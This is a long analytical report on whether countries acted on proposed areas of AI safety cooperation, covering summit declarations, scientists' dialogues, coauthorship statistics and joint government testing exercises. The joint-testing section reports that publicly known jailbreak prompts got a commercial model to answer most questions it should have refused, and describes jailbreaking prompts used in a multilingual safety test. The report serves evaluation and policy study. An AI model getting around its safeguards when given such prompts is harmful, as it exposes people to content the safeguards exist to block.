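# Follow-through on proposed areas of AI safety cooperation

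## The lists and what counts as acting on them

In international cooperation on AI safety, two or more countries try to reduce the risks of advanced AI systems together, through research, testing, technical standards or diplomacy. Governments held their first summit on the subject in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. Since that autumn, governments, their testing bodies and groups of scientists have published a series of documents naming topics on which countries should work together. Most include methods for testing AI models, and some include incident reporting, emergency planning and ways of checking that another party keeps its promises. A *cooperation area* is a topic that a published document names as suitable for joint work.

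Some cooperation areas have since led to joint tests, papers or guidance, while others have only reappeared in later documents. Telling them apart requires knowing who agreed to each list and having a fixed rule for what counts as acting on it.

Governments do much of their joint work through AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. TIME traced the first ones to the Bletchley summit, where the UK and US governments announced institutes that would give them the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. A British minister told Parliament that the UK institute would do testing and research "in partnership with countries around the world". Scientists work separately through unofficial dialogues, also called Track II, in which scientists or former officials from different countries meet without speaking for their governments.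 The best-known series on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, started it in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### Who agreed to what

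Governments or their institutes issued four of the main texts. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States and China. In Seoul six months later, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration with an annexed statement of intent on safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three Seoul texts with their signatories, none of which is China. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) with a joint mission statement. This group ("the Network") renamed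 itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later.

The other texts come from individuals. IDAIS participants have issued a statement at each of their five meetings. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits the first to 19 people who met at Ditchley Park in England two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that they recommended red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of any AI system crossing them. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, covers the second statement, from Beijing, in its entry *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024).

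The scientists held their third meeting in Venice to work out how to enforce those red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) summarises the resulting proposals. The aisafetychina newsletter's *Special Edition* reported the fourth statement, signed in Shanghai in July 2025.

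The Singapore Consensus is a longer document, a research agenda that scientists drew up around a conference in Singapore in April 2025. Euronews (2025) described the first edition. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its lead writers include Casper and Mindermann (2026).

| Document | Date | Who agreed to it | US and China | Main areas |
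|---|---|---|---|---|
| First IDAIS statement | 18–20 October 2023 | 19 individuals | Scientists from both | Red lines, shutdown procedures, safety research |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Both governments | Shared evidence on risks, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, public research capacity |
| IDAIS-Beijing statement | 10–11 March 2024 | Individuals | Scientists from both | Red lines, and cooperation to enforce them |
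| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US only | Joint evaluations and data sets, information about models, incident monitoring, shared technical resources |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US only | Testing guidelines, evaluation data sets, thresholds for severe risk |
| IDAIS-Venice statement | September 2024 | Individuals | Scientists from both | Emergency preparedness, a safety assurance framework, independent research on verification |
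| Mission statement of the Network | 21 November 2024 | Institutes and offices from 9 countries and the European Commission | US only | AI safety science and evaluation |
| Singapore Consensus, first edition | Spring 2025 | Individuals | Scientists from both | Risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control |
| IDAIS-Shanghai statement | July 2025 | Individuals | Scientists from both | Red lines, research on systems that are safe by design |
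| IDAIS-London statement | Spring 2026 | Individuals | Scientists from both | AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological misuse, evaluation capacity |
| Singapore Consensus, second edition | July 2026 | Over 100 individuals | Scientists from both | The three areas of 2025, plus societal resilience |

The Bletchley Declaration is the only text in the table that both the US and Chinese governments agreed to, and it is the vaguest. The first part of its agenda is for governments to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. The second part covers each country's "respective" policies, with collaboration "as appropriate".

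A smaller group did the more concrete work at Bletchley. On the summit's second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with executives from AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, issued a separate statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' texts in Seoul, and their statement of intent refers to the testing statement by name. The Network's founders in turn wrote that they were building on the Seoul statement of intent. The membership changed slightly between Seoul and the Network. Italy and Germany had signed in Seoul and were potential members, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China took no part in the testing statement or in the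 later documents that built on it.

The signatories of the scientists' documents overlap. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. When an area appears in both series, that is weaker evidence of broad agreement than if two separate groups had reached the same view.

### Research priorities and joint tasks

Some lists propose research that somebody should do, while others propose things that countries should do together. Only the second kind can be used to check directly whether cooperation followed.

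The Seoul statement of intent belongs mostly with the joint tasks. The UK government's published version, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists possible steps that no country can take alone, including the exchange or joint creation of evaluations and data sets, the monitoring of AI harms and incidents, and shared technical resources. The ministers' statement adds a plan to share evaluation data sets and collaborate on safety testing guidelines through the institutes.

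In this report, follow-through means joint activity on a listed area after the list appeared. Progress on a research priority does not count by itself. Most of the Singapore Consensus consists of research priorities, such as "tamper-resistant unlearning", meaning methods that remove dangerous knowledge from an openly released model so that users cannot easily train it back in. If a laboratory in California and another in Beijing each solved this problem independently, the research agenda would have advanced without any international cooperation.

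The 2026 edition includes a shorter list of joint tasks within the long one. It calls these "areas of mutual interest", where developers lose little by collaborating even with competitors. The first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. Others include certain verification mechanisms (technical ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement), risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The edition states that it does not mark every such area, so the shorter list is incomplete.

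### Holding anyone to a list

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document", and nobody has promised to act on it. Contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba, and staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and of a Chinese state research academy. They gave their views in their individual capacities, so their employers cannot be held to the priorities. No listed contributor is from a US government agency.

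Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers hope the document will inform research funding and encourage competitors to share information, so its results can be compared with those aims. If a funder opened a grant programme because of the document, or two companies began exchanging incident data because of it, that would show it had worked. If neither ever happens, the document will have had no visible effect, though no contributor will have broken a commitment.

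The IDAIS statements raise a similar difficulty. In London the signatories called on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities as a common threat, and to commit to coordinated prevention. The signatories cannot take these steps on behalf of states, and no state signed the statement.

Government texts at least name the parties, so one can ask whether Japan or Canada shared an evaluation data set and expect someone in that government to know. But the wording is loose. In Seoul the leaders wrote that joint steps "may include" the items on their list, several of them only "where appropriate", and neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts contain a procedure for checking whether anyone acted. The Ministerial Statement came closest to setting a deadline. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics on the thresholds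 at which a model's risks would become severe, "with the ambition of" having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This dated task with named parties makes the statement easier to check than anything in the scientists' lists.

### Coordination and collaboration

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In *coordination*, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue those goals independently and in parallel. In *collaboration*, parties pursue shared goals jointly. Signing a joint statement would count as coordination, and running a joint experiment would count as collaboration.

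The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed an intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses but made no joint effort to act on it. Its example of collaboration is a safety research and testing exercise by the US and UK institutes, which staff from both carried out together. (The section on joint testing covers what such tests found.) The paper acknowledges in a footnote that scholars of international relations and of management use these words in conflicting ways, so the definitions are a working convention.

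This convention is useful because it keeps a long list of signatures from being counted as work, but it does not mean that coordination is worthless. In November 2024 the US and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side carries that out alone, inside its own command system, so it counts as coordination under these definitions, and it may well matter more than many jointly written papers. The scale below will rank such a commitment low because it measures joint work, not importance.

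### Five levels of follow-through

Each cooperation area gets the highest level for which public evidence exists:

- **Level 0: nothing found.** No later document, meeting or output on the area has turned up.
- **Level 1: restated.** A later document names the area again.
- **Level 2: people met on it.** Participants from the countries in question held a meeting or workshop in which the area was a subject of discussion.
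- **Level 3: a joint output exists.** People from those countries produced something together, such as a paper, a set of test results, a data set, written guidance or a working communication line.
- **Level 4: outside use.** Someone who was not part of the group that made the output uses it.

A new list of priorities counts as a restatement of the areas in it, however many people wrote it together, because otherwise every list would earn level 3. "Nothing found" doesn't rule out unpublished work. Governments do not publish everything, and Bucknall and colleagues note that how states manage the risks of working with a rival is opaque. A 0 for two governments is therefore less certain than a 0 for academics, whose work normally ends in publication. An area can also skip levels. For example, two institutes may publish a joint test before anyone has restated the area.

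The levels do not correspond exactly to coordination and collaboration. A restatement is coordination at most, and a joint output nearly always comes from collaboration, but a meeting can be either. Delegates are coordinating if they read out national positions and collaborating if they draft a test protocol together.

Evaluation methods, the techniques for measuring what an AI system can do and how it behaves, are an example of how the scale applies. Governments named this area at Bletchley in November 2023, using the phrases "appropriate evaluation metrics" and "tools for safety testing". If nothing had followed, the area would be at level 0. The Seoul statement of intent raised it to level 1 in May 2024 by listing the joint creation of evaluations.

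The clearest example of Level 2 is the set of technical workshops that members of the Network held in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a major AI research conference. After that meeting, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the Network's new name and the UK's role as coordinator. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from UK AISI (the British institute now called the AI Security Institute), reports the outcome. Members agreed on eight points, for example that evaluators should fix their objective before running a test and should report enough of their method for others to repeat it. They left five questions open, including how much information evaluators should publish when the details could help someone misuse a model.

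In 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results from different evaluators comparable, draw out a model's full capability during a test, and log and debug the runs. This joint output puts evaluation methods at level 3 among the Network's members, because it is their first agreed guidance on method. Level 3 could be dated earlier if results from particular tests counted, since the U.S. Department of Commerce announced findings from a first multilateral testing exercise when the Network launched in November 2024.

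The members wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. The area would reach level 4 if such an organisation outside the Network adopted the guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the guidance but names no outside user, so the evidence supports only level 3.

The level does not measure a list's *added effect*, which is the part of the joint work that would not have happened without the list. For evaluation methods, the evidence of an added effect is mixed. The Network's founders expressly built on the Seoul statement, which supports a causal link. But the British government had already set up an institute to test models in partnership with other countries before the Seoul meeting, and that would probably have led to some exchange of methods anyway.

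### Why allies and rivals need separate grades

The level 3 grade for evaluation methods applies to the Network, and China is not a member. The United States and China both endorsed evaluation work at Bletchley, but that alone does not justify giving cooperation between them the same grade. Each area therefore needs one grade for cooperation among allies or close partners and another for cooperation between rivals.

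An average would hide the difference between allies and rivals. If allied institutes are at level 3 in some area and rival governments are at level 0, the mean of 1.5 describes neither, and it could rise every year through allied work alone while the rivals still had no contact with each other.

The risks of cooperating in the same area also differ between pairs of states. Bucknall and colleagues describe what a state may fear from safety work with a rival. The research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more useful. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The work could also help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets, because testing whether a model can assist with biological or nuclear weapons draws on closely guarded knowledge.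 And a partner acting in bad faith could plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Allies face these risks too, but they already share secrets under existing arrangements and have less reason to expect sabotage. Reaching level 3 on weapons-related evaluations would therefore be a much bigger step for the United States and China than for the United States and the United Kingdom.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may suit rivals best. They judged risk and feasibility, and did not set out to measure the benefits of each area or to settle which is best. Their conclusion is also not independent of the lists. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, and Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped write both this paper and the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which cites the paper to support its passage on areas of mutual interest.

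Governments also started from different points. Allied governments had channels for joint technical work before 2023, so a joint test between them may owe little to any list. The US and Chinese governments had far less in place. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the two had established an AI dialogue and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A modest step between those two governments can add more than a polished document from the Network.

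For rival pairs, governments also have to be graded separately from everyone else. US and Chinese academics write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and they already did long before the first list appeared. Scientists from both countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and worked through a draft agenda that included a section on evaluation methods, which earns them level 2 in that area. The grade does not extend to the two governments, just as Chinese signatures on an IDAIS statement do not commit the Chinese government.

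## Research papers written together across borders

American and Chinese academics were publishing together long before 2023, so a joint paper on AI safety does not by itself show that anyone acted on a list. A change in the pattern could show it, such as a larger rise in joint papers on the listed topics than expected from earlier trends. Bibliometric studies, which count publications and sort them by author, institution and subject, cover the years before the lists fairly well but the years since much less thoroughly.

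### The record up to 2022

Bucknall and colleagues tracked, by year, the countries where American AI safety researchers' foreign coauthors worked. China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest partner in 2017 and has stayed first since. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign coauthor.

The figures come from *CAT* (Country Activity Tracker), an online tool that follows AI research, patents and investment by country. It is run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Documentation* explains, with examples, that a paper adds one to the count for each pair of countries among its authors' institutions. A paper by authors at New York University and Oxford adds one to the US–UK count. If an author at Peking University joins them, the paper also adds one to the US–China and China–UK counts. Adding a second American university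 would not change the counts. A paper with institutions in *k* countries adds one to each of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 counts, so papers by teams from many countries weigh heavily in the totals.

Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. Their chart ends before the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023, so no list can have caused any of the collaboration it shows.

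ETO's later count, *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives each country's output but not the number of joint papers. It found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Output grew by 312% over the period. American organisations had authors on 30% of the articles, European ones on 18% and Chinese ones on 12%. Even if every article with a Chinese organisation had also had an American one, the two countries would have written about 5,400 together in six years (12% of 45,000). The true number must be far lower, because most safety papers from either country are written within that country alone or with other partners.

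### A drop in machine learning papers

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, a newer study by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), has drawn attention to a possible fall in joint US–China research. They collected 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and mid-2024, sorted them into five subfields by conference, and took the authors' institutions from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. They did not separate out safety research, so the study describes only the wider AI field.

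International papers became more common in most subfields. By 2020–2024, about 40% of computer vision papers and 31% of language processing papers had authors in more than one country. But the international share dropped sharply in the same period in machine learning, which the study represents with papers from the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

For that last period, Li and colleagues broke international collaboration down by country pair. The US–China pair had the largest share overall, at about 12.4%. In machine learning its share was only about 8%, less than those of the US–UK and US–Germany pairs. They suspect that worsening relations between Washington and Beijing explain the drop.

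They may be right, but they calculated the US–China share only for 2020–2024, so the 8% figure doesn't show whether the share has changed since 2015–2019. They also cite Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, which found that joint US–China publications on AI grew by 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate since 2010. The number of publications still grew, though, and the finding covers all AI research over a single year.

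Missing data could also have produced part of the drop. An author with no institution in the database cannot make a paper count as international. The study's list of highly cited papers gives no institution for the first author of several papers, including the Google paper that introduced the language model BERT. In the same years that machine learning became less international, its measured share of papers with industry authors also fell, to 11.4%. Li and colleagues attribute that fall to companies doing more of their research alone. But both measures rely on authors' recorded affiliations, so gaps in those records would lower both. Checking a few hundred papers by hand could settle how much the gaps matter.

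The study's second measure of international work also needs care, because it depends on how many authors a paper has. For each paper, Li and colleagues calculated the fraction of all possible author pairs that cross a border. A paper with *n* authors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If exactly one author works abroad, *n* − 1 of those pairs are international, so the fraction is 2/*n*. This gives 1 for a paper with two authors, 0.5 for one with four and 0.2 for one with ten.

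Larger teams therefore lower the score even when just as many papers have a foreign author. In the study's "AI" subfield, the average team grew from 2.5 authors per paper in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024. By this measure, international collaboration declined in all five subfields after an earlier peak, in most of them after 2010–2014, and larger teams probably explain some of that decline. The machine learning score of about 5% in 2020–2024 is too far below the others for team size alone to explain, which is one more reason to check the affiliation data.

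### A decline that began before the lists

Other studies give better evidence that research ties between the two countries weakened, but they cover science in general or a wide range of technologies. Scientific American reported that the share of China's papers written with American researchers peaked in 2017 and had fallen by 6.4% by 2023, the largest decline for any partner country in the analysis. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, places the turning point for critical technologies in 2019. It gives less weight to papers that also involve other countries, so large international teams cannot explain its result as they could under ETO's rule.

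US–China collaboration seems to have declined later in AI than in research overall. Japanese government analysts found that joint US–China papers across all subjects fell by 5% in 2021, while international papers in general rose by 7%. ETO compared this with its own data and saw no such decline in AI. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced AI collaboration through 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 in *Science and Public Policy*. They date the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and describe 2022–2025 as a phase of "strategic bifurcation", in which rivalry reshaped the network.

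By this dating, the new phase began more than a year before the first list. A comparison of totals would then probably show fewer joint papers after 2023 than before, but this would not mean that the lists had failed, because joint work on the listed topics might have fallen even further without them.

### Bias research as a single topic

ETO's data do not divide AI safety into topics, so they cannot show whether Americans and Chinese write together more on, say, evaluation methods than on other subjects. Studies of single topics can fill part of this gap. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers research on bias in AI systems, which could serve as a comparison because it is not among the main areas on the lists.

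China ranks fourth among the United States' partners on this topic, with 13 joint papers, behind the UK (29), Canada (17) and Germany (14). China ranks first in AI safety as a whole, so a figure for the whole field can be misleading about any single area within it.

Chinese researchers also depend on this collaboration much more than American researchers do. The 13 joint papers were about 3% of the 389 bias papers with authors at American institutions, but more than a fifth of the 60 with authors at Chinese institutions. Losing US–China collaboration would barely change the American total, while Chinese researchers would lose their largest group of foreign coauthors. The next largest group, in the United Kingdom, accounted for five papers.

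ETO omits a country pair from a year's data if the two countries wrote fewer than 25 papers together, because errors in matching authors to institutions could account for much of such a small count. Even counted together, the 13 US–China bias papers would fall below that threshold. If ETO divided AI safety into topics, many US–China entries could therefore be blank. A blank would mean fewer than 25 joint papers, not necessarily zero, so scoring it as level 0 on the scale in the first section would be a mistake.

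### Position papers and experiments

Counts of coauthored papers also combine position papers, in which researchers argue for something such as a policy or a set of priorities, with experimental papers, in which they test a system or method and report the results. Both kinds show that people from two countries could agree on a text, but only experimental papers involve the technical work that most of the lists call for.

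*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, is the best-known position paper on AI safety with authors in both countries. Its authors include all four founders of IDAIS. It calls for more safety research and stronger public oversight of AI companies. It reports no experiment, so it counts as a restatement on the five-level scale. The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report also have authors in both countries, but they mainly survey and rank existing research.

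The paper by Bucknall and colleagues is another position paper. Its 22 authors analyse cooperation between the United States and China, but the institutions they list are in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and France. Under ETO's counting rule, it would add one paper to the count for each of six country pairs, none of which includes China. The paper is therefore a joint output of allied countries that only analyses cooperation between the two rivals from outside.

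The paper opens with a sentence from the Bletchley Declaration. When it proposes verification mechanisms as an area for joint research, it refers to the IDAIS meeting in Venice, where scientists had discussed the subject. The researchers chose their four candidate areas partly because people had already advocated cooperation on them. Because of these links, one can say with some confidence that in this case the earlier documents affected what the researchers wrote about.

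Joint experiments are harder to trace because the statistics don't include paper titles. ETO's data set has no information on individual researchers or organisations, and Li and colleagues sort papers by conference rather than by safety topic. Neither source can show whether a laboratory in Beijing and one in California have jointly tested a method for detecting deception in a model since 2023, or compared their evaluations of the same system. The level of follow-through for US–China experimental work in any listed area therefore remains undetermined until someone reviews the individual papers.

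For each candidate, such a reader would need to record:

- which institutions the authors worked at when they did the research
- what system or method they tested, and what they found
- which listed area the experiment falls under, and when that area first appeared on a list
- whether the text, the acknowledgements or the funding statement mentions a list or a meeting
- whether the same people had already written together before.

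Whether the researchers had published together before matters most in judging whether a cooperation proposal led to their paper. Suppose two researchers who have published together since 2019 write a paper on evaluations in 2025 and cite the Bletchley Declaration in the introduction. The citation shows that they know the declaration, but their shared history suggests that they would have written the paper anyway.

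Researchers have also built large shared resources across borders without a government list to guide them. Li and colleagues' collection of papers includes some with unusually many authors. One describes ROOTS, 1.6 terabytes of multilingual text that 54 authors from universities and companies in several countries assembled for training language models. Another, from 2022, has 77 authors and describes GEMv2, a set of multilingual tests for text-generating systems. When governments put the joint creation of data sets and evaluations on their agenda in Seoul in 2024, researchers were already used to producing them together, so a new joint benchmark may owe more to that experience than to the Seoul text.

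### What the counts can get wrong

All these statistics assign papers to countries by where the authors work, regardless of nationality. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), which reuses ETO's figures, attributes an article to a country if at least one author is affiliated with an organisation there. If a Chinese citizen at Stanford writes a paper with an American colleague at Berkeley, it counts as purely American. If she moves to Tsinghua University before they finish their next paper, that one counts as a US–China collaboration.

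It is just as easy to make the reverse error and count papers as international when they are little evidence of whether rivals cooperate. A researcher who holds posts in Shanghai and Boston, and lists both, can produce a "joint" paper without a coauthor. A paper written within one multinational company would also count as international. Microsoft, for example, has run a research laboratory in China since 1998, and its staff there could write a paper with colleagues in the United States.

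Correcting for this by following individual researchers from job to job is difficult because the databases often confuse people with similar names. Li and colleagues note that Chinese names cause particular trouble. OpenAlex credits one "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, which probably belong to many different people.

Hong Kong raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *Whose fairness?* counts Hong Kong separately from China, and reports three joint papers between the two as international collaboration. A study that counted Hong Kong as part of China would not treat those three papers as international, but it would add any papers Americans wrote with colleagues in Hong Kong to its US–China total. Totals from two studies are therefore comparable only if both treat Hong Kong the same way.

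The results also depend on how AI safety is defined. No authoritative definition exists, so ETO wrote its own, had staff label sample articles by it, and trained a classifier to sort the rest automatically. The definition is deliberately broad and covers the robustness and explainability of AI systems, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring of systems in use. A paper on making an image classifier less sensitive to noise would qualify, although few of the people who drafted the lists had such work in mind.

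ETO's definition excludes research agendas, and papers on public policy are less likely to count. Its figures would therefore leave out the Singapore Consensus and might leave out the *Science* paper. This suits a study of technical follow-through because it excludes documents that mainly repeat the lists, but it means that ETO's count does not cover all joint writing on AI safety.

ETO also misses AI safety articles that appeared only in Chinese, because it searches English titles and abstracts. This lowers its count of China's papers more than its count of joint papers, since international teams usually write in English. Dividing the joint papers by ETO's total for China would therefore overstate the share of China's AI safety papers that have foreign co-authors.

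Recent counts are also hard to interpret because publication takes time. Researchers who planned a project after reading the Bletchley Declaration had to find money and partners, do the work and get it through peer review. Few could have published before late 2024, and databases then need more time to collect the records. ETO warns that its counts for recent years are incomplete. *Data Processing*, a page from AI Supremacy Index, an independent project that reuses ETO's files, lists the years up to 2023 as complete and 2024 and 2025 as unfinished. An apparent drop in 2024 would therefore be weak evidence of a real decline, because missing records could produce the same drop.

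### A before-and-after test

To find an added effect, one would compare listed topics with unlisted ones, before and after the lists appeared. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Let *r* be the share of American papers on a topic that have a Chinese coauthor. The estimated effect is

(*r* listed, after − *r* listed, before) − (*r* unlisted, after − *r* unlisted, before).

In an invented example, 10% of American papers in each group of topics had a Chinese coauthor before the lists. Afterwards, the share was 8% for listed topics and 5% for unlisted ones. Joint work declined in both groups, but the estimated effect of the lists is (8 − 10) − (5 − 10) = +3 percentage points. The lists may have prevented part of a decline that political tension or new legal limits would otherwise have caused, which a comparison of totals would not show.

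The calculation is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the lists. That is doubtful, because people who draw up lists tend to choose subjects in which interest is already growing, so the listed topics might have pulled ahead anyway. A researcher would have to check whether they were already pulling ahead before October 2023.

Unlisted topics are also getting harder to find, because by 2025 the Singapore Consensus alone covered most technical safety research. A comparison can instead use the dates when topics were added to the lists. Governments named evaluation tools at Bletchley in 2023, the scientists in Venice called for research on verification in 2024, and the Singapore Consensus added societal resilience as a main area only in 2026. Until then, resilience research could serve as a rough comparison group for evaluation research, though some earlier documents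 touched on related subjects such as emergency preparedness.

There are so few joint papers that even a well-designed test could miss a real effect. If the papers appear independently of one another, a count of 13 will typically vary by about 3.6 (the square root of 13) from one period to the next by chance. A rise from 13 papers to 17 would therefore not be evidence of an effect. The count would have to roughly double, to about 26, before chance became an unlikely explanation. If a list led to three or four additional papers on a topic, the test would not detect that effect.

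The available data are not sufficient for this test. ETO's complete years of data end barely two months after the first list, and its AI safety figures are not broken down by topic. Li and colleagues include papers up to mid-2024, but they group everything from 2020 onwards into one period, which mixes the years before the lists with the months after. Zhang and colleagues include papers up to 2025, but they study AI as a whole. The test would need at least two complete years of data after 2023, a topic label for each paper, and individual counts below ETO's limit of 25.

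Until such data exist, the fact that American and Chinese researchers still write safety papers together is not evidence that the lists had an effect. They would very probably have kept doing so without the lists, though perhaps in smaller numbers. The histories of particular projects would be better evidence, for example if a team's members first met at an IDAIS meeting, or if an experiment was paid for by a grant whose call for proposals names the Singapore Consensus.

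## Joint testing by government AI institutes

In a joint testing exercise, institutes from several countries run agreed tests on the same AI systems and compare results. The institutes publish who took part, when they ran the tests and what they hoped to learn. This makes the tests easier to trace than coauthored papers, which seldom explain why their authors worked together. The Network completed three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Two of its members, Korea and Singapore, then ran a further test by themselves.

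| Test | Results published | Who took part | Models tested | Tasks and languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public question sets, one of them in 14 languages |
| Multilingual exercise | From February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of 10 languages |
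| Agent exercise | From July 2025 | The same nine | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages, plus 119 hacking puzzles |
| Korea–Singapore test | From January 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | Three unnamed models | 12 workplace and personal tasks |

The institutes designed these tests mainly to improve their methods. The results are better evidence of whether two institutes can get the same answer than of how dangerous the newest models are.

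### American and British tests of unreleased models

The US and British institutes agreed to work together before the Network existed. On 1 April 2024, seven weeks before the Seoul summit, their governments signed a memorandum under which the institutes would develop tests together and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model.

In November and December 2024 the two institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, two commercial models to which the developers had given them early access. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and they published the results together. They also tested Claude with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The American testers used jailbreaks that were already public and got Claude to answer most of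 the questions it should have refused. OpenAI's o1 did about as well as the comparison models on most tests, but it solved some cryptography puzzles that none of the others had.

These tests came closer to what governments and AI companies had discussed at Bletchley than any of the Network's exercises did. But they involved only two countries and depended on the companies' consent.

### The pilot of 2024

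In the Network's first exercise, staff from the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that they ran the tests in October and November 2024 so that they could present results when the Network launched. They used three benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and MMMLU covers many subjects in 14 languages. The first two were probably too easy to show differences between good models, but the institutes accepted this because they wanted to study the testing procedure.

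The three institutes got different results even on school mathematics. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Singapore first measured 89.9% of answers correct, against 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed the model different lengths of reasoning. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

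On SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately used different instructions. They measured performance by the F1 score, 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where precision *p* is how much of the model's answer is right and recall *r* is how much of the right answer it gives. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and scored 82.7%. The Singaporean and British teams used basic instructions and scored 77.5% and 73.3%, respectively.

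These scores are all correct, and they show that a model's measured ability depends on how much effort the tester puts into eliciting it. This matters if governments ever attach consequences to a score. If the limit on this test had been 80%, the same model would have exceeded it when tested by the US institute but not when tested by the UK institute.

### The multilingual exercise, step by step

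Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise. The members presented it in Paris in February 2025, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). A fuller account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), describes each step in enough detail to show how such a test works.

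The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and took 699 English prompts from three public collections. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Some were harmless requests, included so that a model could not do well by refusing everything.

The institutes then produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages, choosing languages their staff spoke fluently. Software did part of the translation, and native speakers checked it. Translating into Cantonese was slow because the software kept mixing in Mandarin, and the Canadian institute translated only 148 prompts into the language.

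To be scored as acceptable, an answer had to be relevant and not enable harm. Singapore wrote a guide for the human annotators and had a third AI model, the judge, label every answer as well. When the human and the judge disagreed, the human label counted. The annotators found that some answers were gibberish or off topic, so the institutes added a "not applicable" label.

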